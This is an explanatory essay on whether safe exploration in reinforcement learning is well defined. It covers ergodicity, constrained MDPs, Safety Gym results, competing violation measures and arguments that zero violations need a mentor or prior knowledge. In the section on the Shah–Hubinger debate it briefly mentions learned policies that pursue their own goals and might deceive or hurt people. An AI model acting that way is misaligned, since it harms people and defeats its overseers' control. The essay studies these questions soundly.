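# Whether safe exploration is a well-defined problem in reinforcement learning, and the case for a mentor or parent

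## Learning by trial when some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from a numerical score. Nobody tells it which action is right, so it tries different actions and shifts towards those that have scored well. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that most distinguish the method.

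Learning by trial and error is risky when an error can do lasting damage. A chess program can start another game after a loss, but a crash can destroy a helicopter that is learning to hover. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learner gather the experience it needs without doing that kind of damage. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is well defined when stated this generally. Following the disagreement requires about a dozen terms, most of which can be explained with one small example.

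### A robot, a charger and a stairwell

A hypothetical cleaning robot starts in the bottom left corner of a room laid out as a grid of three rows and five columns. Its charger is in the bottom right corner, and an open stairwell lies between them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Middle | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Bottom | start | stairwell | stairwell | stairwell | charger |

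The robot is the *agent* and the room is its *environment*. The *state* is the agent's situation, which is either one of the twelve cells with a floor or a thirteenth state, lying at the foot of the stairs. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and driving into a wall leaves the robot where it was. *Reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. The robot loses one point for every move and gains twelve for docking at the charger. At the foot of the stairs, it can no longer drive and receives zero reward. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, given what it has seen. An *episode* is a stretch of experience with a definite end, in this case one trip to the charger, after which the robot starts again from the bottom left.

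The shortest route goes up one cell, right along the middle row and down to the charger. It takes six moves and nets six points, or one point per move on average. The detour through the top row takes eight moves and nets four points.

Together these pieces make a *Markov decision process* (MDP). García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as four items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the chance of each next state, for every state and action) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. The usual aim is to maximise the expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because of discounting, an ordinary learner treats even a permanent loss,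 such as the one at the stairwell, as finite. With γ = 0.99, losing one point per move for ever lowers the return by 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points.

### Why a learner has to explore

If the robot knew the transition and reward functions, it could compute the six-move route without moving. Reinforcement learning deals with the case where it doesn't know them. *Exploration* means taking actions whose results the learner does not yet know, in order to learn from them. The alternative is *exploitation*, or acting greedily, which means choosing whatever looks best so far.

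Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner loses by never exploring. They generated 2,000 random problems, each with a single state and ten actions of unknown average reward, and let each learner make 1,000 choices per problem. The purely greedy learner levelled off at about 1 point per choice, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. It found the best action in only a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of that action gave low rewards, and it never tried the action again.

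The simplest remedy is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. At ε = 0.1 the learner usually found the best action early on, but it kept making random choices, so it never chose the best action more than 91% of the time.

An occasional random pull on a slot machine costs little. A robot following the same rule, with ε at 5%, can fall down the stairwell even after it has learned the shortest route. On each move beside the stairwell, one action in four leads over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 0.05 × ¼ = 0.0125. The chance of still being upstairs after n moves beside the stairwell is 0.9875ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 56th move and below 5% at the 239th. The average wait for a fall is 1/0.0125 = 80 such moves. The shortest route has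 four of them (the starting cell counts, since a turn to the right leads straight in), so roughly one trip in twenty ends in a fall. At one move per second, half of a batch of these robots would have fallen after about a minute and a half.

Shrinking ε over time helps less than one might hope. The classic convergence proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, and Sutton and Barto suggest ε = 1/t, where t counts the moves, to meet this requirement while the policy settles. On this schedule, a robot that spent all its time beside the stairwell would have about an 8% chance of still being upstairs after ten thousand moves and 2.6% after a million, and the chance would keep declining towards zero. With ε = 1/t², the robot would have a 64% chance of never falling, but it would explore very little, making fewer than two random moves on average in its lifetime.

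### Traps, resets and ergodic environments

The textbook includes an exercise named Cliff Walking. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, after which it immediately returns to the start. Sutton and Barto ran two algorithms on it with ε = 0.1, and both learned the penalty for falling only by falling. Q-learning, which values each action as if all later moves will be the best ones, learned the route along the edge and kept falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa, whose estimates take the random moves into account, learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

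They could do this because every fall ended in a *reset*, which returned the agent to the starting state without the agent having to get there itself. The cleaning robot has nobody to carry it back upstairs, so the foot of its stairs is a *trap*, a situation from which the agent can no longer reach the rest of the environment or its reward.

An environment without traps is *ergodic*. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define this to mean that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Replacing the stairs with a ramp that the robot can climb would make the room ergodic.

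The word "ergodic" also has a narrower use. An MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states according to fixed probabilities. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls such a chain ergodic if every state eventually leads to every other and the chain does not get stuck in a cycle. A proof in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects the two uses. It shows that if every state can be reached from every other under some policy, then a policy of uniformly random moves can also get from any state to any other. In the room with the ramp, a robot that moved at random would eventually visit every state and return from it. Exploring would take time and lose points that the robot could later earn back.

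Most guarantees in the field rest on an assumption of this kind. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. The assumption may be that the environment resets periodically, or that every state is reachable from every other. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) relies on a weaker form, which requires only that under at least one optimal policy the agent keeps visiting every state in the long run. The stairwell violates even that condition, since no policy brings the robot back up.

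### What the assumption leaves out

Researchers usually measure a learner by its *regret*, the amount by which its reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is normally the best possible policy, though Plaut and colleagues use a mentor. A good guarantee ensures that total regret grows more slowly than the number of moves, so the average regret per move shrinks to zero.

The benchmark here is the shortest route, which earns one point per move. If a robot loses 100 points through a single blunder and then drives perfectly, its average regret is 0.1 after 1,000 moves and 0.01 after 10,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If a robot goes down the stairs at move 56, it falls another point behind the benchmark with every later move, and its average regret climbs towards 1. An error that no later good performance can make up for is called a *catastrophe*.

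*Asymptotic optimality* requires an agent eventually to act as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. The fallen robot meets this standard. Every policy collects zero reward from where it now lies, so its regret relative to the best policy available there is zero. A reader who sees the word "optimal" in a theorem could easily miss that a trapped agent satisfies the definition, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) say so outright in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

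The ergodicity assumption has also shaped the algorithms. In an ergodic environment, an algorithm can explore by favouring whatever it has seen least. R-MAX, Moldovan and Abbeel's example, adds a bonus equal to the largest reward in the environment to every transition it does not know well. The cleaning robot's drop into the stairwell stays unfamiliar for as long as the robot avoids it, so that move keeps the bonus. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems; most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption with that of Gaussian noise. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real one because it assumes such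 failure is impossible. This criticism matters little for a program that learns a board game, which it can restart without harm, but a good deal for machines that drive or fly.

### Prior knowledge and limits on cost

A robot that must learn about a stairwell without falling down it needs information from another source. Part of that information can be a *prior*, the probabilities an agent gives to possible environments before it has any experience. Suppose the robot's camera shows a dark patch, and its prior puts 90% on a rug and 10% on a hole. Its floor sensor, pointed at the patch from the next cell, reads "no floor", which it does 90% of the time over a hole and 10% of the time over a dark rug. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence, by weighing 0.1 × 0.9 for the hole against 0.9 × 0.1 for the rug. These are equal, so the probability of a hole is now 50%,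 and the robot has learned something about the patch without driving onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel regard this ability to learn about an action before taking it as critical for safety, so they let the agent's beliefs about different places be correlated. If the prior treated every cell as independent, the robot could learn about the stairwell only at the stairwell itself.

The designer can also write the danger into the task. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost signal c next to the reward, together with a limit d:

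maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value. If each fall has a cost of 1 and we ignore discounting within a trip, setting d to 0.02 allows one expected fall in fifty trips. With 5% random moves, the route along the stairwell leads to about 0.05 expected falls per trip, which exceeds the limit, while the detour through the top row leads to about 0.014, which is within it.

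This formulation limits only an expectation, so it still permits falls, here one in every fifty trips. The limit also applies to the policy that the designer wants at the end, which may be a poor guide to what happens during learning. Once the random moves stop, for example, the route along the edge never leads to a fall and so satisfies any limit. Keeping within the limit from the first move is much harder, because the learner does not yet know where the dangers are. Plaut and colleagues observe that researchers who work on this problem usually give the agent the missing knowledge at the outset, either the exact safety constraint or a policy that is already safe.

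### The dispute

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of environments, an agent that explores enough to become asymptotically optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose that it leave exploration to a *mentor*, who can pick actions on its behalf. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised their paper, took them to be saying that safe exploration is not a well-defined problem, since nobody knows what exploring will bring until someone has done it. He agreed that avoiding all constraint violations, even during training, requires a mentor or parent who already avoids them. But he thought a learner with a good model of its surroundings could still explore safely in a narrower sense, by trying only things whose outcome is uncertain but which it is confident will do no permanent harm. The idea of a teacher was not new to the field, as García and Fernández list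 learners that ask for help as far back as 1997. A mentor can help because they may already know what the learner could otherwise find out only by risking a catastrophe.

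## What "safe exploration" can mean

Whether safe exploration is a well-defined problem depends on the definition. Researchers use at least six, and the same training run can satisfy one and violate another. Most concern what happens during training, but one concerns only the final policy, and another does not involve counting violations.

### One training run, six standards

Suppose the cleaning robot moves to a flat without stairs, with a vase on the floor. The designer rules out touching the vase, so each touch is one constraint violation. The robot trains for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 moves each. It touches the vase once in each of episodes 2, 5 and 9, and never again. In the table, Cᵢ is the number of violations in episode i.

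| Notion | Condition | Verdict on this run |
|---|---|---|
| Zero violations throughout training | C₁ + C₂ + … + C₁₀₀₀ = 0 | Fails |
| Violation probability below δ | P(at least one violation) ≤ δ, either per episode or over all of training | Over all of training, one run cannot decide |
| Expected cost under a budget | E[Cᵢ] ≤ d in every episode | Depends on d |
| Total violations as a measured quantity | Report C₁ + C₂ + … + C₁₀₀₀ | Scores 3; there is no pass mark |
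| Safety of the final policy only | The limit applies to the policy left after training | Passes, as far as 990 clean episodes can show |
| No state without a way back | From every state the robot enters, some policy leads back | The count of violations does not settle it |

Under the zero-violation requirement, the run has failed by episode 2, whatever happens in later episodes. A run with no touches would have passed, but the robot might have been lucky. An algorithm meets the requirement only if every run it could produce has no violations.

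A limit on the probability of a violation has to specify the period it covers. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of any violation in the whole of training, up to one run in twenty may contain violations, so a single run with violations doesn't show that the limit was broken. Checking that would require repeating the training from scratch many times. A limit of 1% per episode is easier to check. The robot had violations in 3 of its 1,000 episodes, all within the first ten. If each of those ten episodes had carried a risk of at most 1%, three or more of them would contain a violation in no more than about one run in 8,800. The robot therefore almost certainly broke the limit early on, though it may well have kept within it afterwards.

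An expected-cost budget is looser, because clean episodes can offset bad ones. A policy that hits the vase 250 times in one episode out of ten, and never in the other nine, has an expected cost of 25. The robot in the example averaged 0.3 touches per episode over its first ten episodes and 0.003 over all 1,000. Its early average was 15 times the stairwell limit of 0.02, although its average for the whole run was well within that limit. A limit of 25 would have allowed it 25,000 touches over the whole run.

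Someone who cares only about the final policy can ignore the violations in episodes 2, 5 and 9. If the policy had stayed fixed through the last 990 episodes, the lack of violations in them would put the chance of a violation below about 0.3% per episode, with 95% confidence. But a learner's policy keeps changing, so a careful designer would test the final one separately.

Moldovan and Abbeel build on the last standard, and the log of violations is little help in judging whether a robot meets it. The robot passes if the vase wobbled three times and stayed upright. If the designer counts the vase as part of the state, the robot fails if the vase shattered in episode 9, because the robot cannot restore it. The robot could also fail with no violations in the log, by rolling down a step into a sunken bathroom and getting stuck there.

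A robot that never moves scores perfectly on all six standards. They are hard to meet only when the robot must also learn its task, so a fair comparison of two algorithms should include their rewards as well as their violations.

### Safety Gym and the case for constraints

In November 2019, the AI company OpenAI released a set of simulated rooms for training robots and proposed what to measure in them. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), said the field had no universal consensus on the right formalism. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argued that the field should settle on constrained reinforcement learning, which uses a constrained Markov decision process to keep cost separate from reward and set a limit on it.

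They argue for constraints by pointing to problems with the alternative, which is to put a penalty for accidents into the reward. OpenAI describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the fine is too severe, the car may learn nothing. Nobody can work out in advance which fine will produce the collision rate they want, and even a fine that eventually leads to careful driving doesn't ensure careful driving during training. With a constraint, the designer picks the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

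Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that this only moves the difficulty, since someone must now write a correct cost function. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They criticize the standard that an agent must always be able to return to earlier states, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A cleaning robot that followed it strictly could never burn the rubbish. The standard also permits reversible harms that a designer would want to rule out, such as a bruise that heals.

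As Ray and colleagues admit, the formalism alone does not specify how to stay within the limit while exploring, or how to grade an attempt. For grading, they recommend reporting the current policy's average reward per episode, its average cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of training steps. They treat the cost rate, which is three in a million in the vase example, as a measure of regret with respect to safety, and defend it as a direct measure of how often unsafe things happened. They concede that a much longer run can average away early damage (ten times as many clean episodes would cut the robot's rate about tenfold, with the same three touches), and that wild swings in cost can produce the same rate as steady behaviour.

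Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which slides on a plane; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each must reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The layout of the room changes at the start of every episode. Eighteen environments contain things to avoid, including fragile vases and moving obstacles, and they return a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe.

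Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, two standard methods, were trained only on the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added the kind of adjustable penalty just described. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates the penalty from scratch at every update, to try to enforce the limit throughout training. The table gives averages over the eighteen environments, with three runs in each, as multiples of PPO's result. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeded the limit.

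| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two algorithms with adjustable penalties almost met the limit by the end of training and cut the number of unsafe steps along the way by about three quarters, but they lost most of their reward. CPO kept more of the reward but missed the limit on almost every environment, contrary to the results on easier tasks in the paper that introduced it. The results are weakest for Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of it. A robot that has hardly learned to walk will not bump into much, so its low costs are little evidence of safe learning.

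The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps, and the Point and Car robots trained for ten million steps. A training run that kept to the limit on average could therefore include 250,000 unsafe steps, or 2.5 million for Doggo, which trained ten times as long. These steps are harmless in a simulator, and the limit is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but such training falls far short of OpenAI's stated ambition of a car that learns to avoid accidents "without actually having to experience them". Ray and colleagues themselves wrote that an algorithm that neither models its surroundings nor stores past experience must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

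### What later benchmarks count

Later researchers mostly kept the idea of a cost budget but disagreed over which violations to report. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost and cost rate both treat a rare, severe lapse like a string of mild ones. In their example, two paths around a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but on one the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, while on the other it repeatedly enters its edge for at most three steps at a time.

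Their alternative is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps by the episode's length. In an episode of 50 steps, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. They take the highest score in each batch of episodes and average these separately for each third of training, because they expect the most exploration at the start and do not want low scores later to hide it.

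Eckel and colleagues also regard brief contact with the forbidden zone as useful, because it shows the learner where the edge is. On this view, a good explorer commits some violations but keeps them short. This conflicts with the zero-violation requirement, and it would be a poor rule for a cliff edge or a pedestrian. It suits the heating system they mention as an application, where a few minutes of discomfort do no lasting harm.

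The measures in use in 2026 vary just as much. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained algorithms, includes a measure of how far the cost exceeds the budget during training, as a fraction of that budget. A score of zero means the method never went over. On the Humanoid Velocity task, all the methods satisfied the limit at the end, but every one except the FOCOPS algorithm had exceeded it during training. A table of final results would not have shown this difference. Even a perfect score permits violations up to the budget, so with a limit of 25, the three touches of the vase would not affect the score.

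*CSPO* (2026), which introduces a new constrained algorithm, uses a measure that would not count the touches for a different reason. It defines violation frequency as the share of training epochs (batches of episodes) with an average cost over the limit, counting only epochs after the first 30% of training. This makes sense for studying how steadily an algorithm behaves once it has settled, but it leaves out the period when the agent has learned least. All three of the robot's touches happen in the first 1% of training.

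*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts violations from the first training episode, reporting both the share of episodes over the threshold and the average excess in those episodes. With a threshold of zero, the robot scores 0.3% with an average excess of one touch, which fairly describes what happened. With a threshold of 25, it scores zero on both measures.

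*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) is stricter about the single episode and more lenient about training. It counts a whole episode as a violation after one breach of a constraint, but it counts only held-out trials, so its figure excludes anything that went wrong while the agents were learning. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains survival from step to step, but its evaluation uses eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym and a suite designed around expected cost instead, again with a limit of 25. Two papers can therefore both report low violations while measuring quantities that aren't comparable.

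### Accidents, intentions and who does the exploring

None of these measures depends on why a violation occurred. The robot could have hit the vase in a random move, while looking behind it for the charger, or to move it out of the way. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger debated online with Shah and Alex Ray, first author of the Safety Gym paper, about which of these cases "safe exploration" should cover.

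Shah first separated two kinds of exploration. *Across-episode exploration* comes from a rule that people wrote into the training algorithm, such as epsilon-greedy. The policy has no control over it, and the benefit comes in later episodes. *Within-episode exploration* is something the policy itself does because the information will help it before the episode ends. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota. One monster's health varied from game to game in training, so the program would go and check it in the current game.

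According to Shah, machine learning researchers usually use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent makes no mistakes, even accidental ones. Hubinger had been writing about policies that acquire their own goals in training and explore to serve them. Shah took him to mean by "safe" that an exploring agent does not try to deceive or hurt anyone. Shah thought the two problems were almost unrelated and did not want them to share a name. Either problem can easily occur without the other. A robot might smash a vase because it moves at random, with no aim at all, or because it wants to be rid of the vase, in which case smashing it is no mistake.

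Hubinger answered that "accident" has no clear meaning until someone specifies whose point of view is meant. For an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident, which covers most of AI safety. For the model, an accident is a failure it did not intend, and a model that avoids those is merely competent. Relative to the training objective, every failure to cope with a new situation is an accident. He proposed instead to define safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration, mainly by reducing the reward lost to it.

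Shah replied that he had been reporting the field's definition, which he thought made sense for the systems of the day but not for powerful AI systems. For example, an engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions knows what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide the training. Shah also asked for a situation that fits Hubinger's definition but not "preventing accidental mistakes", or the reverse. Hubinger said he could not give one, because he doubted that "preventing accidental mistakes" was a meaningful concept.

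But it is not hard to construct an example where the two definitions differ. When a random move sends the robot the long way round an empty room, it loses a point and breaks nothing. Removing such moves saves points during exploration but prevents no violation. When real damage is possible, the two definitions mostly agree, because Hubinger was willing to count the designer's constraints as part of the objective. The disagreement was more about terminology than about which algorithms would help.

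Ray, who said he was not attached to particular terms, doubted that the distinction between the two kinds of exploration would last. People learn without dividing their lives into episodes, and he expected episode boundaries to become obsolete in machine learning too. He also expected a continuous scale to replace the sharp line between accidents and everything else. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but its owner would also like it to avoid motions that wear out the joints. This is a problem for every definition that counts violations, because someone has to decide where on the scale a violation begins. Hubinger accepted that he had perhaps overemphasized the distinction between the two kinds of exploration. Shah thought that even without episodes, they would still differ in whether the training process itself rewards the agent for exploring.

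### Three readings of "not well-defined"

The phrase "not a well-defined problem" is Shah's. It does not appear in the main text of the paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, and an earlier version, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), makes no stronger claim. In that version, Cohen and Hutter call their result bleak for the field and ask their colleagues to "pin down what exactly we are trying to achieve, since familiar desiderata are unsuitable". The later version with Catt keeps that sentence.

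The claim that safe exploration is not well-defined is false if it means that no definition exists. Each row of the table above gives a condition that a programmer could check, or at least estimate, once the designer has said what counts as a violation and set any limits. Ray and colleagues trace the constrained formalism back to 1999. Hubinger's complaint about accidents doesn't apply here, because violations can be counted without referring to accidents.

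It is more plausible that the definitions exist but nobody can meet them without assumptions. The reason in Shah's summary, that nobody knows beforehand what exploring will bring, supports this, since such ignorance makes a standard hard to meet but not unclear. How far the claim holds depends on the standard. A robot that knows nothing about vases can keep to a budget of 25 touches per episode by learning from the first few. It can also end with a safe policy this way, as long as it survives its early mistakes. It can't learn this way if the standard is zero violations or if some states offer no way back, because even one mistake is too many. Shah thought zero violations would require a teacher who already satisfies the constraint. Even so, a problem can be well defined and have no solution. Trisecting any angle with ruler and compass is a precisely defined problem that geometers have proved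 impossible.

On a third reading, there are many definitions and no agreement among them. The evidence for this is strong. In 2019, Ray and colleagues listed about half a dozen competing notions of safety, including low variance in outcomes and steady improvement in reward, neither of which mentions harm. Papers from 2026 still differ over whether the early part of training counts. This disagreement causes practical problems, because an engineer who reads that an algorithm "explores safely" learns almost nothing until they find out which limit its authors used and when in training they began applying it. Authors therefore need to name their standard, which they can do in a line, but the disagreement doesn't make any of the separate problems less well defined.

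Cohen and Hutter combine the second and third readings. They find asymptotic optimality unsuitable as a standard, and they prove that it is dangerous. They add that even experimental work will be "deeply aimless" if researchers don't know which formal results are possible. But they also propose a formal aim, an agent that comes to do at least as well as its mentor, so they probably believe the problem can be defined.

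Cohen was blunter when he announced the paper online. He wrote that, in his view, exploration isn't safe and one should have a person or some trusted entity do it instead, and that the paper can be read as a justification of that view. This goes further than the request in the paper to specify the goal, and it also differs from Shah's summary. Calling exploration unsafe requires already knowing what safe exploration would mean.

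## Why zero violations need outside knowledge

A learner that knows nothing about a danger can meet the zero-violation requirement only by luck. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it avoids an action because it may lead to Hell, it may miss Heaven.

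### Two mirror-image worlds

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in front of two identical doors, one leading to its charger and the other to an open shaft. In world A the charger is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. Everything the robot senses before it moves is the same in both worlds, so whatever rule it follows, it picks the left door with the same probability p in both. It falls with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the robot falls with probability 1/2 or more.

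A robot that always goes left never falls into Hell in world A and always does in world B. Choosing by a fair coin gives it an even chance in each world, and no rule can guarantee better in both. A cleverer learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the robot has nothing to learn from until it goes through a door. Suppose Heaven gives one point per move and Hell gives none. After T moves, a robot that entered Hell on its first move is T − 1 points behind a mentor who entered Heaven. Any rule therefore has an expected regret of at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the two worlds, so its average regret per move doesn't shrink to zero as T grows.

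Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches the same conclusion in general terms. Because of traps, no agent can guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than the number of moves, even if it knows its environment is on a finite list. The shortest such list has two environments, like the two worlds here.

The odds get much worse with repeated choices. If a robot faces ten pairs of doors in a row, and the safe door in each pair is chosen independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. A robot that doesn't randomise survives in exactly one of them. While it is still running, it has learned only that its earlier choices were right, which doesn't help it choose the next door, so its ten choices could have been fixed in advance. A robot that randomises is equivalent to one that picks a fixed sequence at random. Its chances of survival in the 1,024 arrangements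 therefore add up to 1, so in at least one arrangement its chance is at most 1/1,024.

This depends on the choices being independent. If the robot knew that the safe door was on the same side every time, there would be only two arrangements, and after surviving the first pair it would know the safe door in the other nine. Its guaranteed chance would return to 1/2. Knowing how one danger resembles another is very useful, but the robot can't learn this at the doors without risking a fall.

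### Dropping the premises

The argument assumes that the robot has no prior knowledge, sees no warning signs, cannot undo a mistake and knows of no safe action. Dropping any of these four assumptions helps the robot, but not always enough for it to achieve zero violations.

Suppose the robot has prior knowledge and is rightly 90% sure of the safe door in each pair. Its chance of getting through all ten pairs is only about 35%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to be rightly 99.9% sure at each pair. A guarantee of zero violations requires a correct prior that rules out one of the two worlds entirely.

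Warning signs can also help an agent avoid violations, but only if it already knows what they mean. In one task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, the agent has to reach a goal without touching water. It also receives the value of a safety constraint, a number that must stay positive even during learning. If such a number falls as the water gets closer, an agent that understands it can turn back in time. Now suppose a lamp hangs over one of the robot's two doors and could mark either the charger or the shaft. If somebody swapped what lies behind the doors and left the lamp where it was, the robot would see exactly the same scene, so the 1/2 bound applies again unless the robot already knows what the lamp means.

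A robot trying to learn the meaning of a warning sign from experience would probably have some bad experiences. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) describes an agent that started with a cautious estimate of where it could safely go and widened it as it learned. Its final policy kept it safe in nearly every situation where safety was possible, but while learning it entered the failure region four times in twenty episodes, the last time in episode 15. Even one failure would be too many if it were fatal. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person does after serious food poisoning. This works only if mild harms resemble serious ones, and it still involves some harm.

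Making mistakes reversible prevents catastrophe but doesn't help the robot meet the zero-violation requirement. Suppose a lift at the bottom of the shaft brings the robot back up. It can try a door, fall, and use the other door from then on. The fall wastes only a few moves, but it still counts as a violation. With ten pairs of doors and a lift at each, the robot always reaches the end. But whatever its strategy, there is some arrangement of the doors in which it falls at least five times on average, and some arrangement in which its chance of arriving without a fall is still at most 1/1,024.

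The last premise is the easiest to drop. If the robot knows that standing still is safe, it can guarantee zero violations by never moving, but it will never find the charger. Liaw and Plaut (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, their agent faces a new situation and either abstains or commits to carrying out an existing policy. Abstaining always scores zero and reveals nothing. Committing scores at most one point but can lose any number of points. They assume that committing scores better than abstaining in familiar situations, and that its score changes by at most L points per unit of distance between situations.

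The hard case is when every situation is far from familiar ground. Take L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, each at distance 1,000. Committing might always gain one point or always lose 999, and the agent can't tell which until it commits. Let q be the probability that it ever does. If committing is harmful, its expected regret is at least 999q. If committing is beneficial, its expected regret is at least 1,000(1 − q), because it misses 1,000 points if it never tries. Whatever q is, one of these is at least about 500. If the distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does this regret, and the average regret per round never goes to zero.

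Caution does work under milder conditions. Liaw and Plaut show that if situations come from a fixed distribution, an algorithm that abstains unless the situation is similar to ones it has seen can bring its average regret down to zero. All this assumes that abstaining is safe, which is often untrue of moving machines. A driver who lets go of the wheel in a bend, for example, may crash. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent can't avoid violations by stopping just before an unsafe state. Every policy it uses while learning has to keep it safe indefinitely.

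### Three kinds of assumption

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions researchers use to get around the Heaven or Hell problem into three types. The table applies each type to the robot and its two doors.

| Assumption | Forms it takes | Effect at the two doors |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are recoverable | Regular resets; every state reachable from every other; judging the agent only by what it can still achieve after its errors | The robot may fall, but the fall costs little or is left out of the score |
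| Prior knowledge | The exact safety constraint; a fully safe policy, combined with regular resets | The robot knows of a safe door before it moves |
| External help | A mentor the agent can ask | The robot finds out which door to take without trying either |

The lift example showed that an agent can still commit violations when its errors are recoverable. Prior knowledge and external help can bring violations to zero. A known safe action and a sign with a known meaning both count as prior knowledge, because the agent has to be told about them or built to recognise them.

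Plaut and colleagues favour external help, the least common of the three. They accept that developers could train an agent in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, but they expect any sufficiently general agent to run into something new after it leaves. Its prior knowledge might not cover the new situation, whereas a mentor could look at it when it came up. Liaw and Plaut warn that as the number of AI systems grows, there may not be enough people to supervise each one, and that an agent may have to act before help arrives. Together, these points suggest that developers should save the mentor's time for situations that nobody foresaw.

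### Does the knowledge have to come from a teacher?

In December 2019, before he commented on the paper by Cohen and Hutter, Shah wrote about Safety Gym, where a policy starts out knowing nothing about the constraints, so it has to violate them to learn what they are. He concluded that "in this framework we could never get down to zero violations". He wrote that a guarantee would need "some other source of information, typically some sort of overseer", but he did not yet insist on a teacher who already satisfies the constraint.

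His earlier wording is the better one. The two doors show that the robot must get the information that separates world A from world B in some way other than going through a door. A teacher could provide it, but so could a floor plan. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, agree that zero violations are impossible for an agent that starts with no information about its system. They supply the information as a policy already known to be safe. It might consist of hand-written rules, as in self-driving cars, or come from human experts, as in the running of mobile phone networks. (The limit they enforce is on expected cost per episode, so their "zero violation" does not mean zero accidents.)

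*GoSafe* (2021), a method for tuning robot controllers, allows no failures and starts from settings that engineers can often get from a simulation or from knowledge of the field. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) requires even less. Its method needs no stabilising policy to start from and no model for testing actions in advance. It does need the system's recent history, which the paper describes as the minimum needed for zero-violation safety. None of these methods requires a teacher to be present while the agent learns.

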